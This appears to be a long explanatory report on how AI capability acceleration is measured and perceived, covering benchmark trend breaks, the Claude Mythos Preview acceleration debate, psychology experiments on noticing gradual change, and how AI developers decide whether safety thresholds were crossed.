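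The project concluded that jumps of more than about ten years are rare. Ten divided by 37 is not a sound estimate of the chance of a huge jump in AI, because the project deliberately looked for jumps and often tracked several measures of one technology.

A search for single large jumps might also miss gradual acceleration. If AI helps to improve AI, each step might be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts acknowledges that this would not strictly count as a discontinuity, even if growth eventually became very fast. A running total could detect such a change.

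### The dispute over 2024

The best-known claim of a trend break in AI is that progress sped up in the spring of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rise in the best ECI score at about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after, and warns that ECI estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

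Ho and colleagues found nearly the same break. Capability on their original scale rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterward. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the 2 they required, so their method would not have flagged an acceleration. When they added data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the rates at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for other models.

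OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the supposed break. Requiring the two trend lines to meet could explain the gap, because an upward jump in scores moves the meeting point earlier. Suppose the best score had been rising by 6 points a year until September, when it jumped by 3.3 points and then began to rise by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the steeper line falls 8 points a year faster than the other, so the two would meet five months earlier, in April.

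The rival explanation is that the tests changed. Around 2024, designers produced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks that reasoning models do best. Benchmarks released since then also separate models more sharply, with discriminations averaging about 1.5 times those of older ones. The ECI's method may not fully correct for this. If the new benchmarks really separate models twice as sharply but the method estimates 1.5 times, steady progress would look a third faster than it was. For this error to explain all of a 90% acceleration, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 1.9. A larger share of reasoning tasks in the index would also favour reasoning models, even if they had improved no faster at anything else.

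METR's agreement with Epoch AI is therefore weaker support than it looks. METR's shortest tasks are single software actions, while its longer ones combine many. As the product model shows, a small gain in reliability per step greatly improves the chance of completing a long chain of steps. Models improving at a steady rate could therefore appear to speed up when they moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and they made that move at about the time of the apparent speed-up.

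Several tests could separate the two explanations:

- Researchers could write difficult new benchmarks that require little reasoning and run models from 2023 onwards on them. A real, general acceleration should appear there too, and one produced by the choice of benchmarks should shrink or vanish.
- They could test recent models without reasoning training on the newer benchmarks. If those benchmarks exaggerate everyone's progress, these models should also seem to speed up. If they favour reasoning in particular, only reasoning models should.
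- They could repeat the search for a break using a different curve to relate capability to scores. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits benchmark results about as well as the logistic curve. An acceleration that disappeared when they changed the curve would owe more to the method than to the models.

Existing checks are inconclusive. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and the fourth of Epoch AI's measures, showed no acceleration, and its discrimination is lower than that of the newer reasoning benchmarks. This result favours the rival explanation, but it comes from only one benchmark. Ho and colleagues got almost the same overall rate of progress when they removed benchmarks at random, but random removal keeps the mix of old and new tests roughly the same, so it can't settle this question.

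They also looked for signs that developers had trained for particular tests. Models scored slightly higher, by about a fifth of a year's progress, on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Reasoning models were a real advance and can do long tasks that earlier models couldn't. But nobody has separated that advance from the change in benchmarks well enough to say the 90% figure measures it.

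### The slope before Mythos Preview

The question of a trend break came up again in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the 32-step network attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the company's own version of the ECI, which is fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted two lines to its own record-setting models, trying a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

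The ratio of the slopes ranges from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break is placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The higher ratio relies on a single step over two months, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so it has the same weakness as the ratio of 3.0 in the example with a model every three months.

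Anthropic acknowledged that its trend had few data points and that it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks. Most of the tests in its collection were too easy for Mythos Preview to give much information about exactly how capable it was. A different reasonable selection could have made the model's lead look larger or smaller.

Anterola and colleagues used the same scores to try out a common threshold for all developers. They propose that a developer has crossed it if a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate the rate by dividing the gain in score between two of a developer's record-setting models by the time between their releases.

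Anterola and colleagues chose a factor of five because it reconciles two companies' policies. Anthropic's doubling, sustained for a year, adds one extra year of progress. OpenAI's fivefold rate adds the same amount in three months, if that is what "several months" means. Since OpenAI's version requires the faster pace, they treat it as a minimum that every company has already implicitly accepted. That should make it easier to agree on, but it also means the rule has no effect until progress becomes extremely fast.

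One estimate, using scores read from Anthropic's chart, puts Mythos Preview at 161 and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, at 145. It leaves out Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months before Mythos Preview. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is about 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16.4 a year. The recent rate is therefore 2.66 times the baseline, well below 5 times. To reach 5 times, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

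The same 2.66 is above Anthropic's own multiple of 2, so by this measure Mythos Preview passed the first part of Anthropic's threshold but fell far short of the proposed common one on the same data. However, the pace had lasted little more than four months. At the baseline rate, Anthropic would have gained 6 points in that time instead of 16. The extra 10 points equal about seven months of normal progress, compared with the twelve implied by either company's threshold.

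Whether the rate doubled depends on the method. Anthropic's fitted line also starts at Opus 4.5, but it gives 28.8 points a year and a ratio of 1.86, while Anterola and colleagues get 43.6 points a year and a ratio of 2.66. One reason may be that a fitted line doesn't have to pass through every score. If Opus 4.5 scored somewhat below the earlier trend, a calculation that starts from its actual score counts the return to that trend as faster progress.

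### Why the cause of an acceleration matters

The second condition of Anthropic's threshold is that the doubling is plausibly due largely to AI automating research or engineering, rather than to more staff or computing power. Only acceleration from AI automation is self-reinforcing, because the better models it produces may speed up the next round further. If the acceleration came from one very good idea that researchers had, progress may return to normal once they have used it.

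Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled its pace. The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without much help from AI. This evidence is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, though it shared more of them with external reviewers.

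Second, the steeper slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI that contributed to it would have been an earlier model. Third, staff looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself and found most of them overstated. In some of the "discoveries", the model had competently carried out a person's plan.

The remaining reason concerns how much productivity gains speed up research. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It argued that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

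That estimate is sensitive to how progress is assumed to depend on productivity. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, and it takes a fortyfold rise in productivity to double progress, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold rise speeds up progress by only about 30%. If the power were 0.4 instead, a fourfold rise would speed up progress by 74%, and less than a sixfold rise would double it. Nobody has measured this power precisely, and the survey figures are rough too.

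Anthropic also says that its slope test can rule out an AI-driven acceleration, since there can't be one if progress isn't accelerating. This isn't quite right under the company's own definition, which compares progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. For example, if good ideas were becoming harder to find, progress by people alone might have fallen by half. If AI then doubled that rate, the trend would stay straight and the test would detect no acceleration.

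Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in other data, such as whether scores on benchmarks of AI research skills are also rising unusually fast, or whether the company has suddenly begun to use more computing power. But they argue that a rapid acceleration may deserve extra safeguards whatever caused it. Defenders have less time to prepare for a dangerous capability that arrives early, whether people or machines sped up the work. This is a good argument for basing the first response on speed alone and responding more strongly if AI is probably the cause.

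### Starting points, release dates and baselines

The verdict on Mythos Preview changes a good deal with the choice of starting model. Using the scores that Anterola and colleagues read from the chart, and their baseline of 16.4 points a year:

| Progress to Mythos Preview from | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 407 | 20.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
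| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

On these readings, Anthropic's models had gained only 7 points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Part of the later burst may have made up for that slow period. An analyst who starts the comparison just after a lull will find an acceleration more easily than one who includes the lull.

The ratio also depends on release dates, which the company controls. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio from Opus 4.5 would have been 1.8 instead of 2.7. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Counting to that date gives a ratio of 3.9, but this is probably too high, since the early version may have been weaker and staff presumably had Opus 4.5 before its release too. Anterola and colleagues would ideally use the dates when models became available inside the company.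 Because companies often keep these dates secret, Anterola and colleagues note that auditors may have to check that a developer isn't delaying releases to stay below the threshold.

Long gaps between releases can hide a burst of progress. If a developer moves at five times the normal rate for three months and at the normal rate for the next nine, but releases nothing until the end of the year, its average rate for the year is only twice normal. When releases are very frequent, consecutive models are less than three months apart. The proposal therefore compares the new model with the most recent record-setting one that is at least three months older.

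Whether progress has sped up enough to cross a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Anthropic's policy once used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, while OpenAI's uses 2024 alone. If AI progress sped up in 2024, including the slower earlier years in the baseline makes the threshold easier to cross. On Epoch AI's figures, for instance, a future pace of 30 points a year would be almost four times the rate before April 2024 but twice the rate after it.

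Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed reference period because a rolling baseline can hide repeated accelerations, just as it hides small gains in level. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about 1.5 times as fast as the step before it, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A company whose pace rose by half with every release would never look remarkable if each step were compared only with the previous one, even though after four such rises its pace would be about five times the original.

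Anterola and colleagues see the backward-looking design as an advantage, because by the time the test shows that a developer has crossed the threshold, the developer will probably be moving even faster, with the new model helping its researchers. That makes a positive result hard to dismiss. But a safety team learns almost nothing from a negative result for Mythos Preview about how the model itself will affect the pace of research, which is what the team most needs to know.

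### What later models did to the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. According to the Opus 4.7 system card, Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the trend line through Opus 4.6, which is within the usual error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. A ten-year jump, the size AI Impacts considers rare, would have been 136 points.

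Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that Anthropic's progress had returned to normal. It came so soon after Mythos Preview that the earlier model had little time to influence it. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the ratio of the slopes, because it didn't beat the company's record. A test that includes only record-setting models can miss signs that a fast period has ended.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index and found that the version of Mythos Preview released in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests, including the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. The index mostly measures skill at exploiting known software weaknesses, so it shows a jump in that skill but provides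 much less evidence about finding new weaknesses.

Reports of serious, newly discovered weaknesses at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use to help companies search for weaknesses. Older models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort, so, as with the slope, we can't determine the cause of the acceleration from the measurement alone.

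In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. If a lasting acceleration had begun in April, two months of faster progress should have produced a more noticeable gain. For cyber capabilities, at least, the evidence so far fits a one-time jump better than a lasting change in the rate of progress.

The later evidence on general capability suggests a lasting change. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing nearly twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval that excludes an unchanged rate. This estimate covers more models than the April analysis, so it depends less on Mythos Preview alone. Globaia notes in a summary of the findings that METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, so the estimate shares that index's weaknesses. Globaia also explains that METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published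 mainly because METR included newer models that the company hadn't released.

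## Experiments on how people notice gradual change

Most people judge AI progress from their own use of new models and the results they hear about, rather than by fitting trend lines. At some point they decide that AI has changed in an important way. Psychologists have studied how people reach this kind of conclusion about school grades, the weather and the colours of dots. Only two of the experiments below involved AI, so applying the others to AI takes some guesswork.

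### How many signs people need

Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein ran ten studies for *The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (2017). Participants considered a series of small signs, such as a student's grades or an athlete's games, and said when the signs added up to a lasting change. They needed fewer bad signs to conclude that someone had declined than good signs to conclude that someone had improved. In one study, people who saw the same graphs of the economy and public health found the change more meaningful when the researchers presented it as a decline.

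O'Brien and Klein think this is partly because people find it easier to believe that good things can go bad than that bad things can improve. They found a similar asymmetry in judgments of character. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* reports that readers of stories about fictional people needed more evidence to see a moral improvement than a moral decline. O'Brien's 2020 review, *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, argues that these tipping points depend on the person and the situation as well as the evidence.

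If the asymmetry extends to AI, users will be slow to accept that models have improved and quick to decide that a new release is worse than the last. But someone who fears losing a job to AI may see a more capable model as a change for the worse, and might notice it sooner than a satisfied customer would. The studies don't show which view of AI is more common. They also can't show which participants were right, because there is no correct number of bad grades at which a decline becomes real.

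People also misjudge how much evidence they will wait for. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Some participants saw the evidence piece by piece and stopped once they had made up their minds. Others saw a sample and predicted how many pieces they would need. The first group used fewer pieces than the second group predicted. An analyst who plans to wait for several more releases before deciding may therefore decide after the next one.

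O'Brien (2024) proposes that whether people perceive a change depends partly on whether it would be worth responding to. If so, two people could honestly disagree about the same test results because only one of them would have to halt a project. This is a general theory, and O'Brien didn't develop it for AI companies.

### Noticing the signal and neglecting its source

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a problem that has a right answer. A computer drew balls from one of two urns, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. It started each series of ten draws with the red urn and could switch to the blue urn before any draw, but could not switch back. The 40 participants, recruited at the University of Chicago, knew how different the urns were and how likely a switch was. After each draw, they estimated the probability that the computer had switched.

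Those two facts should have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the urns are 60% and 40% red, and the chance of a switch is 2% per draw, the probability that the computer has switched is 7%. If the urns are 90% and 10% red, and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, the probability is 96%.

Participants took the two facts into account, but not enough. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect", because people attend mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. As a result, people are more likely to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and to underreact when signals are precise and change is common.

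One simple comparison in the first study is less convincing than it looks. In the noisiest and most stable system, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 5.6 percentage points but raised it by only 2.2. In the most precise and changeable system, it should have raised the estimate by 23.1 points but raised it by only 11.6. The shortfall in percentage points was larger in the second system, as the theory predicts, but as a proportion of the correct change it was larger in the first.

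The second study is better evidence. Massey and Wu chose series of balls so that the correct final probability was nearly the same in nine systems. If people had made only random errors, their answers should have been about the same across the systems. Instead, their answers tended to be too high in the noisy, stable systems and too low in the precise, changeable ones. Of the 32 participants, 29 mostly followed this pattern.

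In the third study, 50 students earned nine cents for each correct prediction of the next ball's colour. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the noisiest, most stable system, they first did so when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most precise and changeable system, they waited until that probability was 90%. Occasional guessing could explain part of the gap, since in a stable system a random guess usually comes when the probability of a switch is low.

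*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu) replicated the same pattern with 30 people, although the journal's assessment noted that other mental processes could produce it. For example, participants might pull their estimates towards the average of all the systems in the experiment. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) tested whether practice helps by giving 240 students 20 rounds each in a single system, with the answers after every round. The bias shrank only modestly, and average performance didn't improve overall.

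AI capability usually rises gradually, whereas these urns switched all at once. But Li and colleagues report that a 2011 study by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen also found system neglect in a task with continuous change.

People are likely to overreact to a single striking AI result, because it is a noisy signal and lasting changes in the rate of progress are probably uncommon. They are more likely to underreact to a large, careful evaluation in a field that is changing quickly. The experiments can't show how strongly people should react to a real release, because nobody knows the true noise level or the chance of a lasting change. A cumulative-sum test at least requires the analyst to write down assumptions about both before the result arrives.

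### Standards that move

People can also miss a change because their standards have moved with it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to accept as blue some dots they had earlier rejected. The other students' standards hardly moved.

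Levari and colleagues tried to prevent this by warning participants that blue dots would become rarer, telling them to be consistent and paying some of them for consistency, but the effect persisted. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants called fewer dots blue. The effect also appeared with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

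If AI-written code used to fail often and now rarely does, a reviewer might start counting clumsy but working code as a failure and report almost as many failures as before. The reversed experiment suggests that people may also call fewer results impressive as good results become common. Both shifts would hide progress from the people who follow AI most closely.

The effect depends heavily on whether people learn if their answers were right. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked people to find abnormal white blood cells in a series of images as the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. When novices received feedback after each answer, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Medical professionals did too, but to a lesser degree. Without feedback,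 neither group's standard changed much.

Results without feedback vary between tasks. Lyu and colleagues describe three studies in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. One found a shift like Levari's, one found a small shift and one found none. The reluctance to report rare things is more consistent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 outcomes from visual search tasks, found that this reluctance grows as the target becomes rarer and that feedback strengthens it.

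Moving standards can therefore make people either too critical of AI or too trusting. A programmer who sees at once whether the code runs may, after many successes, stop catching the model's rare mistakes and overestimate how reliable it has become. An editor who judges AI-written essays gets much less feedback, and may keep finding new faults in them and underestimate how much the model has improved.

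People's sense of what is normal can also change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and time of year, but less so if the area had had similar temperatures in recent years. The researchers estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

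The posts were just as negative in tone when the unusual temperatures returned, which suggests that people stopped remarking on them without getting used to them. Twitter users aren't typical of the public, and someone who doesn't post about the heat may still have noticed it. The period for AI could be much shorter, since people may use several new models in a year.

A reference point that moves this way works like a rolling baseline. Suppose a user compares each new model with the one they had six months earlier, and models gain 15 index points a year. The user always sees a gain of 7.5 points, even after three years, when the total gain has reached 45. But if the pace doubled, the gain the user sees would double within six months. This habituation therefore hides total progress much more than it hides acceleration.

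### Yes-or-no results look more sudden

Presentation can make a gradual change look abrupt. Liu, Snell and colleagues recruited 799 Americans online for *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* and told them about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends. The temperature group gave the effect of climate change an average rating of 6.6 on a ten-point scale, and the lake group gave it 7.5.

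In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether the graph they saw had a point where the pattern changed. About 73% of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Both graphs came from steady trends with no sudden change. The difference in ratings also appeared with real records from five lakes, although the researchers had picked the lakes with the strongest trends.

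The format affected people's ratings, but there is no correct rating of climate impact, so the ratings can't be used to tell which format gives the more accurate impression. People may also react more emotionally to a frozen lake than to a temperature. In a test of this with 200 people, more neutral labels made a difference where the trend was unclear but not where it was obvious. Participants also saw all 80 years at once, whereas people usually experience a changing climate, or a series of AI models, over time.

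Results from the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack can be graphed both ways, as the average number of steps each model completed or as whether any attempt reached the end. The experiments suggest that the second graph would look more like a sudden change. *Perceiving attitude change*, whose studies had 2,880 participants in total, reports a similar finding about opinions. People thought that someone's attitude had changed more if it went from negative to positive than if it moved equally far without crossing that line. A model that goes from usually failing to usually succeeding may likewise seem to have improved more than one that makes an equal gain entirely below or above a 50% success rate.

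As in the dispute over emergent abilities, the yes-or-no result may be what matters in practice, but it is poor evidence that the underlying skill improved suddenly.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports the most direct test of people's impressions of AI. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

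The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. The gap between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss, since even the most favourable end of the interval is a slowdown. The developers had just done the work, so they weren't relying on distant memories, but they had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without AI. Staff have to make the same comparison when a survey, such as Anthropic's, asks how much more productive AI makes them.

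The slowdown in METR's first trial is out of date as a guide to current tools, and may never have applied to less experienced developers or unfamiliar code. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

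METR didn't consider these estimates reliable, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true benefit was probably larger than the estimates. But the developers' reluctance also reflects their impressions. It shows that they valued the tools more than before, but it is weaker evidence that the tools saved them time.

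The first trial shows that people can be wrong even about the direction of AI's effect, but not that they would be wrong about a change in that effect. If developers always guessed that tasks took two-thirds of the real time, their guesses would still fall when the real time fell. But their error could grow or shrink as the tools improve, and only repeated trials could measure that change.

### Whether impressions run too low or too high

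The experiments suggest that people could miss AI progress that has built up over many releases because they got used to each small change, but also that they could overestimate progress because of a few vivid demonstrations.

Massey and Wu built their theory on an older finding by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, which helps to explain the second prediction. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails. People find four heads in five flips more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 heads in 60 flips. But the evidence depends only on how many more heads than tails there are, which is three in the five flips and four in the 60. The probability of a bias towards heads is therefore about 93% after the five flips and 97% after the 60. A short run of spectacular AI successes is like the five flips, and a modest gain on a long benchmark is like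 the 60.

Another problem with demonstrations is that people share successes more readily than failures. If a thousand users try a difficult task and the model succeeds 5% of the time, about 50 of them will have something impressive to post. Someone who sees only those posts can't tell that about 950 attempts failed.

Both errors can occur in the same person. A user might be too impressed by a new model's first demonstration and then, six months later, forget how much worse the previous models were. That user would overestimate individual jumps and underestimate the total. Occasional users, who mostly hear about AI through the news, are probably more prone to the first error, and daily users to the second. None of these experiments followed the same people through a series of AI releases, so this is a guess about how the effects combine.

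People's existing beliefs may matter more than either. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of Floridians in which many couldn't detect a five-year rise in temperature. In that survey, personal beliefs and politics influenced people's sense of risk more than the temperature did. Someone who has publicly predicted that AI will stall, or that it will soon surpass people, could be equally hard to persuade.

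Users' impressions can still be useful, because users try models on messy jobs that no benchmark includes, and their work doesn't saturate the way a fixed test does. If an experienced accountant reports that a model can now reconcile a set of accounts that its predecessors couldn't, that report is informative and anyone can check it. Combining reports from many users can also cancel out random errors, but not an error that everyone shares. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, may have shared an error because they all worked without seeing how long each task would otherwise have taken.

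Impressions are therefore more useful for finding things to test than for measuring how much AI has changed. The accountant's report deserves more trust than a statement that AI is twice as good as last year, because it concerns a particular task with a visible result. AI may also still be improving even if recent models feel the same, since steady progress would feel that way to someone whose reference point keeps moving.

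### Criteria, saved examples and blind comparisons

Levari's participants showed that telling people to keep their standards constant isn't enough. Writing down the criterion before seeing the results is better, because it leaves a record that other people can check. It also stops an evaluator who meant to wait for ten results from settling for three.

However, written criteria can lead people to overlook progress that falls short of them. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* (O'Brien, 2022) reports 14 experiments with 10,556 participants. In the first, 401 people compared pairs of organisations or individuals that had tried to improve, one of which had clearly improved more. When both had low scores, 85% of participants chose the better one. When the researchers added a pass mark that both had missed, only 55% did, and the rest said the two were no different. A pass mark that both had reached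 had little effect.

In a second experiment, O'Brien kept the scores the same and changed only the pass mark. With no pass mark, 78% of participants recognised the better performer, compared with 75% when both performers passed and 60% when both failed. A safety threshold could have the same effect on readers of a system card. If one model scores 10% on a dangerous task and its successor scores 40%, readers may treat them as equally safe because both are below a threshold of 50%.

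The effect may be weaker for AI models. O'Brien found that people dismissed partial improvement largely because they took it as a sign that someone wasn't serious about changing. Few people would interpret a model's test score that way, but they could easily think a company wasn't serious if it had introduced only some of its promised safeguards. In either case, evaluators can publish the score and its distance from the threshold alongside the verdict.

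Saved examples can show whether an evaluator's standards have changed. Suppose a reviewer gave an old model's report 8 out of 10 two years ago and gives a new model's report 8 today, which looks like no progress. If the reviewer now marks the old report again, without knowing which model wrote it, and gives it 5, the standard has risen by three points and the new model is better by the same amount. The reviewer should re-mark several old reports, since one score could change by chance.

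In a blind comparison, evaluators give the old and new models the same tasks, remove the models' names, put the answers in random order and ask people which they prefer. Hiding which model is new keeps excitement about the release from affecting the result. The comparison also shows judges the old model's answers, and they may have forgotten how good or bad those were.

The choice of old model matters a great deal. If people prefer each new model to its predecessor 55% of the time, evaluators need about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the same advantage compounds over five releases, people should prefer the fifth model to the original about 73% of the time, and about 35 comparisons are enough. (The advantage compounds in the odds, which are 55 to 45 for one release, or about 1.22, and so about 2.7 for five.)

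Blind comparisons still measure what people like. Judges may recognise a model by its style, or prefer a longer, more flattering answer to a correct one. To measure how much work AI saves, evaluators need to time people on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR's second trial showed that this becomes difficult once people refuse to give up the tools. Evaluators could instead let everyone use AI and randomly assign an old or new model to each task, which would measure the gain between models but not the total benefit of using AI.

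## How AI developers have decided whether a threshold was crossed

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, long before anyone can run the trials that would show conclusively what the model can do. Anthropic has published its reasoning for a series of these decisions. The evidence behind them got weaker as its models became more capable.

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities aim to rule a capability out by giving the model tasks that any model with that capability could do. If the model fails, it lacks the capability. Success doesn't show that the model is dangerous, only that the test can no longer rule the danger out. To establish that a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic uses harder "rule-in" tests, and its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then weigh all the evidence. Anthropic can therefore go a long time without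 ruling a capability in or out, because the model does too well on the easier tests but there isn't enough evidence that it has crossed the threshold.

### When a developer has to test again

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on severe risks, had two triggers for a full assessment. One was a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last fully assessed model. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The other was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

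Suppose a model gets a full assessment once it has four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, and each release has 1.7 times as much as the one before. The second release has 2.9 times as much as the last fully assessed model and the third has 4.9 times as much, so the third gets a full assessment even though no release comes near a fourfold rise on its predecessor. The third release then becomes the new baseline. Resetting the baseline would hide gradual change if assessors compared each model only with the last fully assessed one, but it does no harm if they compare each model with the threshold itself.

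Version 3 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports that cover all of Anthropic's models together. If the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it has to explain how the model changes the analysis. Gains still accumulate between reports, but "significantly" leaves more room for judgement than "fourfold".

OpenAI's rules changed in a similar way. Its first Preparedness Framework, a draft from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. The 2025 version covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. A series of updates with small, expected gains could therefore go without a full assessment until the next major model.

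Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework accounts for capability gains between tests. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and sets an alert threshold below each one. The alert threshold should be low enough that a model can't get from there to the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

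The faster models improve, the further the alert threshold has to be below the actual threshold. If models gain 15 points a year on some scale and the company tests every six months, the gap between the two thresholds has to be at least 7.5 points, plus a margin for measurement error. If the pace doubles, the same gap covers only three months of progress.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as amounts of training compute or stages of development. They also have to update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules determine when developers have to test, but developers still have to interpret the results.

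### Safeguards without a confirmed crossing

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. These include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with weapons. The company had reserved them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it hadn't established that it did.

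In April 2026, eleven months and several models later, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed a revised version of this threshold, but it kept strong filters on Claude Mythos Preview anyway.

Anthropic's next threshold concerned helping moderately well-resourced states with their weapons programmes. In one of the main tests, biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. Graders scored the plans and counted critical failures, any one of which would probably make a plan unworkable. Anthropic announced in advance that it would treat the result as an important signal if the Claude group's average score was more than twice the control group's, or if its plans averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

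| Model that participants used | Score relative to control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 |

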